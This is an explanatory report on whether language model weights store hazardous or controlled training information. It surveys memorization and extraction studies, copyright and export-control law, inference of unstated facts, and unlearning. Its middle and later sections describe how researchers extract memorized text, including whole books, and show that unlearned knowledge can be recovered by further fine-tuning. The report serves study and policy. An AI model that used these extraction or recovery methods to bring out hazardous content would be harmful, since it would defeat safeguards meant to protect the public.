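# Do AI Model Weights Contain the Hazardous Information They Were Trained On?

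## The question, and what weights, memorization and controlled information are

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers build it by running a learning procedure over an enormous collection of documents, which produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. The documents often include scientific and technical writing, some of which may be dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate uses but could also help someone build weapons or cause mass harm. For example, a paper on how a virus spreads is useful to people designing vaccines but could also help an attacker.

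Suppose a developer has trained a model on data that includes dual-use material and wants to post the weights on a public website or send them to a customer abroad. Sending some of the training documents abroad would require a government license. The weights are numbers whose values depend partly on those documents. If the developer sends only the weights, has it also sent the material in the documents?

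Governments face the same question with their own secrets. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning secure sites where AI companies could train models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models already used in classified settings could read secret documents given to them but did not learn from them. Under the plan, models would be trained on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy program to speed up research with AI, raises a milder version of the question. Its executive order, published in the Federal Register, provides for a platform that combines AI models for particular sciences with datasets subject to classification rules. Morgan Lewis' *White House Launches Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Enabled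 Scientific Discovery* (2025), a law firm summary, lists export control among the conditions for adding further datasets. Whether these conditions on the data also apply to the weights trained on it depends first on what a weights file is.

### Training and the weights file

Training software first splits the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and predicts, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its architecture is the design that determines how the weights are combined in this computation. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The software compares each prediction with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts the weights very slightly to make that token more probable. For large models, it does this across trillions of tokens.

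Engineers usually measure the error of a single prediction as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For example, a model might be given the opening line of Shelley's "Ozymandias", "I met a traveller from an antique land", without its last word. If the model gives "land" a probability of 0.25, the error is about 1.39; at 0.9, it is about 0.11. Training lowers the average error over the whole collection of text. It has no separate step for storing or discarding a document. Whatever lowers the error tends to stay in the weights. This may be a rule of grammar, a widely repeated fact or the exact wording of a passage.

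The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Producing text also requires a decoding rule, which picks each next token from the probabilities. Lemley and Cooper, a copyright scholar and a computer scientist, distinguish this rule from the weights in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). Given the same preceding tokens, the weights produce the same probabilities every time, apart from small hardware differences. A rule that always picks the most probable token will therefore produce the same text on every run, while a rule that draws at random according to the probabilities can produce different text from the same weights.

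A technician can point to the particular 1s and 0s that make up a document in an ordinary text file, but this is generally impossible with weights, where the information is spread across the file. Lemley and Cooper stress that the people who build these models typically do not know exactly what a model has retained or where, so the AI companies are not withholding this knowledge. An export official who opened the file would see billions of numbers and could not tell which ones encode chemistry. Researchers instead have to prompt the model and study what it produces. If the output contains a long passage of training text, that is good evidence that the weights encode it, but failing to obtain the passage does not prove that it is absent.

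A model's weights are too small to hold everything it was trained on. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, described compressing 100 terabytes of images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. A file at least 25,000 times smaller than the images can't keep every picture exactly. Computer scientists describe training as compression because a compact set of numbers that predicts the data well is, in a technical sense, a compressed representation of it. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. The comparison fits much of what training does, though Lemley and Cooper point out that the weights preserve some training text with high fidelity.

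*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) describes how American frontier labs have traditionally kept their models closed-weight, which means they keep the weights private, run the models on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. This affects what outsiders can observe. The operator of a closed-weight service can screen requests and block outputs, so its users may never see text that the model has memorized. People who download open weights run the model outside the developer's service and choose their own decoding rule.

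### Stored text, generalized knowledge and hazardous output

People who say that hazardous information is "in" a model may mean that the weights store particular text, such as all or part of a specific document. They may mean that the weights hold generalized knowledge, such as facts, patterns and skills, that is not stored as passages of text. Or they may mean only that the model can produce hazardous output when asked. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

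The claim about stored text has the most exact definition. A model has memorized a piece of training text when its weights encode that text exactly or almost exactly, for example with a comma changed. Memorized text is extracted when the model reproduces it in its output. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Only memorized text can be extracted, but a model may have memorized text that nobody manages to extract.

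When a model has memorized a passage, it gives each correct next token a far higher probability than any other token. Over a long passage, these probabilities multiply. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99 and the decoding rule samples from the model's probabilities, a 50-token passage will come out word for word about 60 percent of the time. If it gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, which is still a good guess, the chance falls to about one in a quadrillion.

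Shelley's sonnet "Ozymandias" can serve as a harmless test case. If a user types the first line and the model continues without error to "The lone and level sands stretch far away," that suggests the model has stored the text, because general familiarity with Romantic poetry would not produce those exact hundred or so words.

Suppose the user next asks which part of the ruined statue is still standing, and the model answers that the legs are, while the shattered face lies half sunk in the sand. The model may have learned this from the poem, but it may just as easily have learned it from study guides and school essays. It could give the right answer even if the developer had removed every copy of the poem before training. A correct answer is evidence of generalized knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the poem's wording is in the weights.

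Then the user asks for a new sonnet in the same manner about an abandoned lighthouse. If the model writes a decent one, it uses the sonnet form, the tone and the theme of ruined pride, which it learned from many poems. No document it learned from contains the lighthouse sonnet itself.

A model can also output a text when its weights contain neither the text nor knowledge of its subject. A user might paste "Ozymandias" into the request and tell the model to repeat it, and Cooper gives an example of this kind to show why matching text is not always evidence of memorization. Software can do the same thing automatically by looking up documents in a separate library and adding them to the request, a technique known as retrieval. Conversely, a service that blocks long quotations would return nothing even if the weights held the whole poem.

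According to Lemley and Cooper, models memorize some works and not others, and the amount varies from model to model. Public discussion often confuses training on a text with memorizing it, and memorizing it with making it extractable. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, the journalist Erik German (2026) reports on companies that use retrieval to let US agencies work with secret documents, and explains well how this separates what a model learned in training from what it looks up. But the article also warns that the right prompt could reveal the contents of any confidential file used in training, which assumes that models memorize all their training text and that outsiders can extract everything memorized. The warning is still a reasonable ground for caution, since nobody can tell in advance which files a model will memorize.

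For dual-use material, the equivalent of the recited poem would be a technical report reproduced word for word. The equivalent of the fact about the statue would be a finding from that report that other publications also discuss, and the equivalent of the lighthouse sonnet would be advice fitted to a problem that no training document addresses. A search for copied passages would detect only the report, although the advice could well be the most dangerous of the three.

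### The legal categories

Copyright protects the expression in a work but not its facts or ideas. This distinction is central to the argument of *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026). Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object that holds a work in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. Lemley and Cooper think that weights could meet this definition for some works. Haviv and colleagues accept that weights encode information about training data but deny that this alone makes the model a copy.

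Personal data, the central term of European data protection law, means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It covers facts as well as wording, so a model that reliably outputs someone's home address could raise the question of whether it contains personal data, even if it has memorized no particular passage about that person.

Export control law covers information as well as goods. The two main sets of US rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs for defense items, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department runs for dual-use items. The controlled information is called "technical data" under ITAR and "technology" under the EAR. Both terms roughly mean information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and both generally exclude publicly available information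 (the published exclusion). It is unsettled how such definitions apply to AI models. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and disarmament, finds that the international standards are open to interpretation and that many states are unsure how to apply them.

Restricted Data is a category in the US Atomic Energy Act. It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and about making nuclear material and using it to produce energy, except for what the government has removed from the category. US law treats Restricted Data as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so a model may be able to generate Restricted Data even if its training set contained none.

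The distinction between stored text and generalized knowledge therefore matters more in copyright than in export control and nuclear law. In copyright, wording is nearly all that matters, so evidence of memorization is central to a case. In export control and nuclear law, a paraphrase of a controlled design is as sensitive as the original. Proof that a model has memorized no controlled document would help its developer, but it would not settle whether the weights contain controlled information.

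### What turns on the answer

The question matters most for open release, because a developer cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them. If the weights count as controlled technology, posting them might count as exporting them to every country at once. If they count as copies of copyrighted works, each download makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper note that this is true even if no one ever prompts the model for the text, though a defense such as fair use may still apply.

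Export law can also apply to a developer that sends nothing abroad, because US rules treat revealing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export." AI companies employ engineers from many countries, some of whom work directly with the weights. If the weights are controlled technology, giving those engineers access could require a license. Intelligence agencies have a related problem, because their cleared staff may see only the secrets they need for their work. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told German that this restriction fails if every analyst's AI assistant has learned all of the agency's secrets.

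Cloud access is harder to classify. A foreign customer who uses a closed-weight model over the internet receives its outputs but not its weights. If only stored documents matter, nothing controlled has crossed the border unless the model reproduces some of them. But if the danger lies in what the model can do for its user, then access is what needs regulating. Governments have begun to restrict access directly. In June 2026, a US directive barred foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

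Someone who steals the weights gets whatever they contain, without the filters of the service built around them. If the file counts as controlled or classified information, the developer may have had to guard it under the rules for such information from the day training ended, and its theft is a more serious kind of security breach than the loss of a valuable trade secret.

Liability also depends on the answer. If the weights hold a copy of a protected work, the developer made that copy during training, whatever users do later. If the model assembles the text only in response to a prompt, the output may still infringe while the weights do not, and the user may bear more of the responsibility. Haviv and colleagues argue that researchers who infer a stored copy from a successful extraction overlook the role of the user, who starts the process, chooses how specific the prompt is, and often supplies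 some of the text in advance.

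## How weights store training text and how extraction measures it

Researchers can test whether weights hold a particular passage because a language model gives a probability to any text, including text it would almost never write. Suppose a 50-token passage followed some opening words in the training data, and the model gives its successive tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Since these probabilities multiply, the model continues the opening with exactly this passage with probability

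p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a researcher runs the model n times from the same opening, the passage comes out at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that every run fails. Small changes in the token probabilities make an enormous difference to the result:

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 tokens | Probability of at least one success in 100 tries |
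|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.6 | practically 1 |
| 0.9 | about 0.005 | about 0.4 |
| 0.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10⁻¹³ |

A single improbable token can make p very low for a whole passage. If 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.001, the average is still 0.97, but p is only about 0.0006. A high p therefore means that the model predicts the passage well at every step, including word choices that a reader would not expect.

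The errors that training reduces add up, over all 50 tokens, to the negative logarithm of this probability, p. So when training lowers the errors on a passage, it raises the probability that the model will reproduce it.

The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether its output matches the next 50. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the older one, the model picks the most probable token at every step, and the test records only whether the output matches. The newer one computes p, the probability that the model would produce those exact 50 tokens, which shows how often the text would come out. A single pass over the passage gives the probability of each token, and multiplying them gives p, so the test doesn't need thousands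 of runs.

### Why researchers ask for about 50 tokens

Any model that has learned English will complete "once upon a" with "time", so that completion isn't evidence that the model stored any particular book. Longer matches are less likely to be coincidental, because each further word multiplies the number of ways the text could have continued. Cooper gives the field's usual minimum length as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words.

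Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured how much the length of the continuation matters. They used OLMo 2 32B because its training data is public, so they could check what it had seen. They tested 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predate the training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the cutoff. The model should not have seen the later passages in training, so they counted any match there as a false positive. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages, and the false-positive rate estimated from the later passages was 1.84 percent. About a quarter of the apparent memorization could therefore be ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent. The 0.04 percent came from a single match, which turned out to be text the model had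 seen in training.

The fifty-token length is a convention, and a match of that length is evidence of storage only if the text is distinctive. A model could continue a list of consecutive numbers for pages without having stored that list. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, whom Cooper and colleagues quote in the book study, writes that when a model reproduces a piece of text that is both long and unique, "the only possible explanation is that the model has somewhere internally stored" it.

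The book study supports this with tests on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training its Llama models. In the example the paper reports in detail, no passage had a probability above about one in 10 quadrillion, except for copyright notices and popular quotations, which also appear in many older sources. The study counts a passage as extracted only if its probability is at least one in 1,000.

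### How much text fits in the weights

These tests examine one passage at a time. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) attempts to measure how much a model can memorize in total, which first requires separating memorization from generalization. A model that correctly gives 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the answer from a training document, or it may be able to do the multiplication. The paper uses "generalization" for what a model has learned about how text of this kind arises in general, and "unintended memorization" for what it has retained about its particular training set beyond that.

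Their measure relies on compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The number of bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the text. Morris and colleagues compare the model under test with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on a much wider collection, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. If a passage takes 150 bits to encode with the reference model and 20 with the model under test, the model under test has memorized about 130 bits of it. A proverb would take few bits with either model, so it would barely count as memorized.

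To find the most a model can memorize, they trained small models on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no grammar or facts, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Each token came from a list of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits. As the researchers enlarged the training set, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers in the weights). Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. With ordinary text, the models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn patterns that many passages share and retained less about each passage.

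At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about one bit for every 520 tokens, so the weights cannot hold all of the training text.

But 3.6 gigabytes is a lot of space for individual documents. The copy of *The Great Gatsby* used in the book study has 270,870 characters, or about 0.27 megabytes of plain text. More than 13,000 books of that length would fit in 3.6 gigabytes without compression, although there would then be no room for anything else. A 20-page technical report of 60,000 characters would take up less than 0.002 percent of the space. The argument that a model is too small to contain its training data is therefore correct for the collection as a whole, but it doesn't apply to individual documents.

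The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 8 billion extrapolates at least 400-fold. Lemley and Cooper warn against treating it as a general fact about large models, which developers train under very different conditions. Later estimates are lower. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small models on random made-up facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter in their larger experiments. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found about 0.785 bits per parameter in tiny models that learned random labels.

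How much a model stores also depends on how often it sees each fact during training. Basareh and colleagues summarize earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Most documents in a large training collection appear far less often than that.

Basareh and colleagues also dispute the assumption that capacity grows in proportion to a model's size. In their experiments, the number of facts a one-layer model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. However, this result leaves out the table that stores those lists, which made up 99 percent of all parameters in the largest experiment. When they counted every parameter, capacity levelled off at slightly over 2 bits per parameter. They tested no more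 than 49,920 facts, so it is unclear what happens in models of commercial size.

These disagreements matter little for whether weights can contain documents. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold nearly 3,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*. Researchers have to look for documents one by one to find out which ones the model does hold.

### Books recovered from models

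In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues did this for 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that several developers, including Meta, used for training. The researchers picked half the books at random and chose the other half to include very popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested each book from beginning to end, moving the 100-token window forward 10 characters at a time, which meant about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby*.

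For each book, they calculated coverage, the share of its text, counted in characters, that lies in at least one passage whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the lawsuit. Both books are in Books3, which the developers of all three models used for training.

| Model | Book | Coverage, passages with p of at least 1% | Coverage, passages with p of at least 50% |
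|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorized little of most books, as with *Sandman Slim*. The largest models had memorized a great deal of a few popular books, but the amount depended on who had trained the model. At the lowest threshold, coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49 percent in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 4 percent in a model of similar size from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 6 percent in one from Alibaba.

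Average extraction rates obscure this variation. Cooper and colleagues tested random passages from all of Books3 and could extract only about 0.6 percent of them from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the same model had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer's report that its model reproduces less than 1 percent of its training data therefore doesn't show how much of any particular document the model can reproduce.

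Extracting a book in 50-token pieces requires already having the book, since each test starts with text from it. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to recover a whole book by giving Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first Harry Potter novel and letting it continue from its own output. It produced nearly the entire 304-page book, with a 99.2 percent match to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling. Lemley and Cooper explain that the researchers' copy from Books3 had British spelling, but the model's output had American spelling. This suggests that Books3 was not the only source of the book in the model's training data.

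Lemley and Cooper tried a similar procedure on *Sandman Slim* and got a different result. The model wrote fluent first-person prose and correctly named the hero, James Stark, although the prompt had not mentioned the name. But none of the text came from the book. The model had some information about the novel without being able to reproduce its text.

Closed-weight models can also reproduce books. In a January 2026 paper, Ahmed and colleagues studied production models, which companies offer to the public as services. Lemley and Cooper cite the paper as evidence that such models can sometimes output nearly word-for-word copies. The section on copyright discusses whether a court would treat the weights themselves as a copy.

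### Repetition, model size and rare documents

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorization, according to *FictionalQA* (2025), which also reports that larger models need fewer repetitions. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that memorization grows more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that models seldom memorize rare text. In one experiment it describes, a model trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as one trained after duplicates were removed.

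Repetition also helps explain the book results. The seven largest models in the book study all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, even though different companies trained them. Both passages contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. A model can therefore memorize parts of a book even if its developer never included the book in the training data.

Larger models also memorize more, and this effect is well documented. The survey describes it as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters adds a roughly constant amount of memorization. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters under the same conditions. The smaller ones memorized less, and they reproduced text exactly so rarely that the study had to compare the models using a looser measure of similarity. The pattern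 does not hold for every book, however. At the 50 percent threshold, slightly more of *Sandman Slim* was extractable from Pythia 12B than from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

Training methods can also affect how much a model memorizes. *Apertus* (2025) reports that its family of open models memorized no Project Gutenberg texts word for word, even at 70 billion parameters, although the developers had put these texts in the training data up to 128 times. The training software had left selected tokens out of the error calculation, so the models never learned an unbroken run of text. By contrast, newer versions of Meta's Llama generally memorized more of specific books than older versions in the same size class.

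This evidence suggests that a model is unlikely to memorize the wording of a specialist report that appears only once among trillions of tokens. Few people quote such reports, and few websites copy them, so most of the training documents that would worry an export official are probably closer to *Sandman Slim* than to *Harry Potter*. But there are several reasons not to rely too much on this inference.

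It is hard to know how rare a document is in the training data. A paper may appear in a journal, on its authors' websites and in several archives, and review articles may repeat its key paragraphs. Developers may also repeat some sources many times during training because they consider them valuable.

The argument also depends on the collection being very large. Morris and colleagues found that models with enough capacity memorized small datasets completely. Their models were tiny and saw the data many times, so the result may not carry over directly. Still, an agency that trained a large model repeatedly on a few thousand classified reports would be much closer to those conditions than a company training on the web, and should expect more memorization.

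Third, repetition can leave traces of a text long before a model can recite it. *Hubble* (2025) inserted chosen texts into the training data a controlled number of times. One test used pairs of sentences with the same meaning and inserted only one from each pair. After as few as four repetitions, the models gave the inserted sentence the higher probability more often than chance. A model may also learn what a report says without learning its wording, as the next section explains.

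### The 2026 dispute over valid evidence

As lawyers began to cite memorization research in copyright cases, researchers argued about what counts as evidence of memorization. One concern is that some studies may overestimate it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that modified versions of three commercial models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books, including single word-for-word stretches of more than 460 words. Their prompts described a passage's content and asked the model to write the passage in full.

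In September 2026, Cooper published a detailed critique. Cooper first objects that the headline percentage counts any match of five or more words. The researchers generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains and counted a match if the words appeared anywhere in that book. With so many attempts, a capable writer who had never seen the book would produce some of its five-word phrases. In 24 of the 243 results, measured coverage was 20 to 51 percent even though no single output shared more than 20 words in a row with the passage it was supposed to reproduce.

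The second objection is that the prompts may have leaked the answers. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions that Frodo and his companion Sam decided late one night to go down to the marsh. The model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the imaginary book, but the summary had supplied nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues removed matches that copied five or more consecutive words from the prompt, but this does not catch words that the model has rearranged.

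Cooper's third objection is that the study lacks the control that would show how serious these problems are. The researchers could have run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, which the models cannot have memorized. They did run a different comparison, using models modified with synthetic stories, and described the result as near-zero extraction. However, their metric still gave 19.4 percent for Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* in one of the models.

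These are strong objections to the headline percentage, though Cooper's own group has developed a competing measure. They don't affect the longest matches, which Cooper accepts as genuine. A 460-word match is more than ten times the usual minimum length, and no summary could have supplied it. The study is therefore good evidence that these models have memorized some long passages of books, but it doesn't establish what share of each book they have memorized.

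On the other side of the dispute, Morris and colleagues argue that extracting a passage does not by itself prove that the model memorized it, because a model can be made to output almost any text. When they trained models on a very large, carefully deduplicated set of ordinary text, the models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, which suggests that generalization explained all the successful completions.

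A different Liu et al. (2025) reported that models can complete texts word for word without having seen those exact texts in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication in which researchers found 1,000 sequences that a small model had memorized, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of the deleted sequences.

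Cooper and colleagues reply in their July 2026 paper that deleting exact copies leaves near-copies, such as the same passage with different punctuation, and the model may have memorized the text from those. The replication also used continuations of only 25 tokens, half the usual minimum, which makes chance matches more likely. Still, the result shows that deleting a document's exact text may not be enough to keep it out of a model.

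To settle such disputes, the July paper proposes that researchers run the same test on training text and on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and claim memorization only if the training text scores higher. This accounts for prompts that give away the text, because the model will also do well on the unseen passages, which raises the score that the training text must beat. However, the comparison is only as good as the match between the two sets, and a close match is not always available. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones.

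The paper applies this to four books by pairing each with a later book by the same author that the model had not seen. The researchers first removed the later books' quotations from older texts, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". In the remaining text, no 50-token passage had a probability above about 10⁻²¹ in Llama 3.1 70B. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and effectively none of a third novel, *Killer Instinct*.

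This threshold is so low that a passage can count as memorized even though nobody will ever see the model produce it. The chance of extracting a passage at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so if p is 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95 percent chance. At a thousand tries per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest reserving the term "extractable" for memorized text that a user could obtain in a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word.

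The distinction matters for policy because the smaller figure is more relevant to what users could get out of a model, and the larger one to what the file contains.

### Why a failed extraction does not prove absence

An extraction test can fail either because the text is not in the weights or because the test did not find it. Cooper and colleagues could extract only about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with an opening of 50 tokens, but nearly 80 percent with an opening of 800 tokens. The weights were the same in both tests, so a researcher who ran only the first would have badly underestimated how much of the novel they held.

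Tests that accept only exact matches also miss text that differs by a word or a comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, counted such near-copies for OLMo 2 32B. They found that at least 2.57 percent of the Wikipedia passages they tested were extractable, compared with 1.42 percent when they required an exact match.

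The comparison with unseen text does not solve this problem either. It limits how often researchers wrongly claim that a model has memorized something, but not how often they miss real memorization. This is deliberate, since researchers generally consider a false claim worse than a missed case. Someone guarding dangerous information may well consider the missed case worse.

The best evidence that weights do not store a document comes from the training data, because a model cannot have memorized a text if neither the text nor a close copy of it was in that data. Only someone with access to all of the training data can check this, which for most commercial models means the developer.

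## Hazardous knowledge beyond stored text, and attempts to remove it

A model whose weights do not store the wording of a sensitive report may still be able to explain the report's findings in other words, and the findings are usually what matters for misuse. A person attempting something dangerous would also get more help from a model that can answer follow-up questions than from one that can only recite a page. The text that models do store is often harmless, like the famous quotations from *Beloved* that seven large models all memorized.

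Researchers who study misuse therefore mostly test models by asking them questions. Many use WMDP, a public multiple-choice test written by subject experts. Its biology questions cover facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues explain in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The test is only a proxy because it measures factual knowledge, not the ability to carry anything out. Random guessing among the four answers scores 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so a model with a middling score may know little biology.

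### Facts that no training document states

If a developer removes every document that states a dangerous fact, a model might still be able to work it out from the documents that remain. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility with harmless facts in *Connecting the Dots*. Their best-known example is the identity of an unnamed city.

Researchers gave Paris the label "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far that city lies from others. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. One statement put the city 16,900 km from Sydney, which only places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows this to two points, and a third determines which is right. Together, the statements identify Paris, although no single document does.

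To rule out shortcuts, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, so the model could not guess from a close neighbor, and added random errors to the distances so they would not match memorized figures. Then they asked what City 50337 was, without showing the model the distances. Across five hidden cities and ten fine-tuned models, the models answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average. When asked which food people commonly eat there, with dishes from neighboring countries as alternatives, the models gave the correct dish a probability of 57 percent. The food question takes two steps, because the fine-tuning data implied only the location and the models had to draw on their original training for the cuisine.

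Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training statements into the prompt, and GPT-3.5 then essentially failed at the city task. This suggests that the models had inferred the city during fine-tuning, not when questioned. If so, the weights held a fact that no document in the fine-tuning data contained.

Other tasks gave similar results. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Distinguishing a 70 percent chance of heads from an 80 percent chance with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples. Models trained on pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 33, could write down the rule "add 14" and often work out the first number from the second.

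The ability was unreliable, however. The models struggled with more complicated rules, and when the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed rules, they did better than chance but still poorly. The fine-tuning data was also much tidier than ordinary training data, where the relevant clues are scattered among many irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. This conclusion may not hold for current models, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both.

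Follow-up studies have found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to pick the risky option in a series of choices. The models then described themselves as risky when asked, although they had been trained only on the choices. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. Both experiments again relied on fine-tuning, so they do not show how often a model makes such inferences from the mixed text of its original training.

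Removing the documents that state a fact may therefore not keep the fact out of the weights. A developer might also have to remove documents that only imply it, such as descriptions of standard laboratory practice, many of which have legitimate uses.

Besides inferring facts about a subject that its developer tried to exclude, a model can learn them directly from text left in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data, and that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents will either leave the unwanted text in or discard the useful text around it. When a model answers a question on an excluded subject, it can therefore be hard to tell whether the model inferred the answer or learned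 it from text that the filter missed.

### Does unlearning delete information or hide it?

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. One standard method, RMU, changes the weights so that text on the chosen subject produces scrambled signals inside the network, and is designed to leave the processing of other text unchanged. The model's score on questions about the subject can then fall close to chance.

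Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, pointed out that such a fall has two possible explanations. The information may be absent from the weights, or it may only be suppressed, meaning that it is still there in a form that ordinary questions no longer bring out.

They define removal with a simple thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949 instead, and a model that learned this date and then underwent the same unlearning. If unlearning really deletes the date, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In their notation, θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U(θ) for the weights afterward and Y for the correct answer, and removal is complete only if

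I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If it is zero, even someone with unlimited skill and computing power could not learn the date from the file.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They applied unlearning to sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then trained the model further without the tested facts and measured how many of those facts it recovered. Since knowing one date doesn't help in guessing another, any fact the model recovered must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

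The models regained at least 88 percent of their earlier accuracy on knowledge from the original training with every unlearning method tested. If the original model answered 80 percent of the questions correctly, for example, the treated model would again answer at least 70 percent correctly. Even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that it ruined the model's general performance, the model regained most of its accuracy on the twentieth-century dates.

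The result was different when the researchers used fine-tuning to teach a model the birthdays of invented people and then applied unlearning. With two of the three methods, less than 35 percent of the accuracy came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. Studies that teach a model new facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is for knowledge from the original training.

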